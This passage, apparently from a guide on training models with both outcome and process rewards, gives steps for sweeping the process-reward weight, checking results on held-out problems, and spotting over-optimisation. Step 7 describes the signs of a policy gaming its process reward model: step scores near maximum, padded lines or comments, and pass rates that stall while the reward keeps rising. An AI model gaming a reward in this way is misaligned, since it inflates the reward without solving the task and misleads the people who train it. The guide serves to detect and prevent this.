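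5. Sweep the effective weight instead of λ. Reasonable values are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, where 1 means that the two rewards vary equally within a group. If the outcome spread is 0.4 and the process spread is 0.2, the corresponding values of λ are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 2. The run at zero is essential, because without it the sweep can't show whether the step scores help at all.

6. Continue the two best runs to full length and repeat each with another random seed. Step scores can help early and do harm later, as in the movie-trailer experiment, so short runs will tend to favor a weight that is too high. Choose the weight on one set of problems and report the result on another. With 400 problems and a pass rate near 40%, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so several weights may look equally good. In that case the smallest is the safest.

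7. Plot the process reward and the pass rate on unseen problems throughout training. The clearest sign of over-optimisation is a process reward that keeps rising while the pass rate stalls or falls. Other warning signs are step scores close to their maximum, growing numbers of lines or comments, more unfinished sessions, and a second PRM that disagrees with the one used in training. If these appear, go back to a checkpoint from before the two curves separated, then lower λ or phase it out.

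8. Repeat the measurements after any change of policy, PRM or problem set. The previous effective weight is a better first guess than the previous λ, because it allows for changes in units and spread. It doesn't allow for changes in the scorer's accuracy, so even a careful conversion needs at least one run on either side of the old value.
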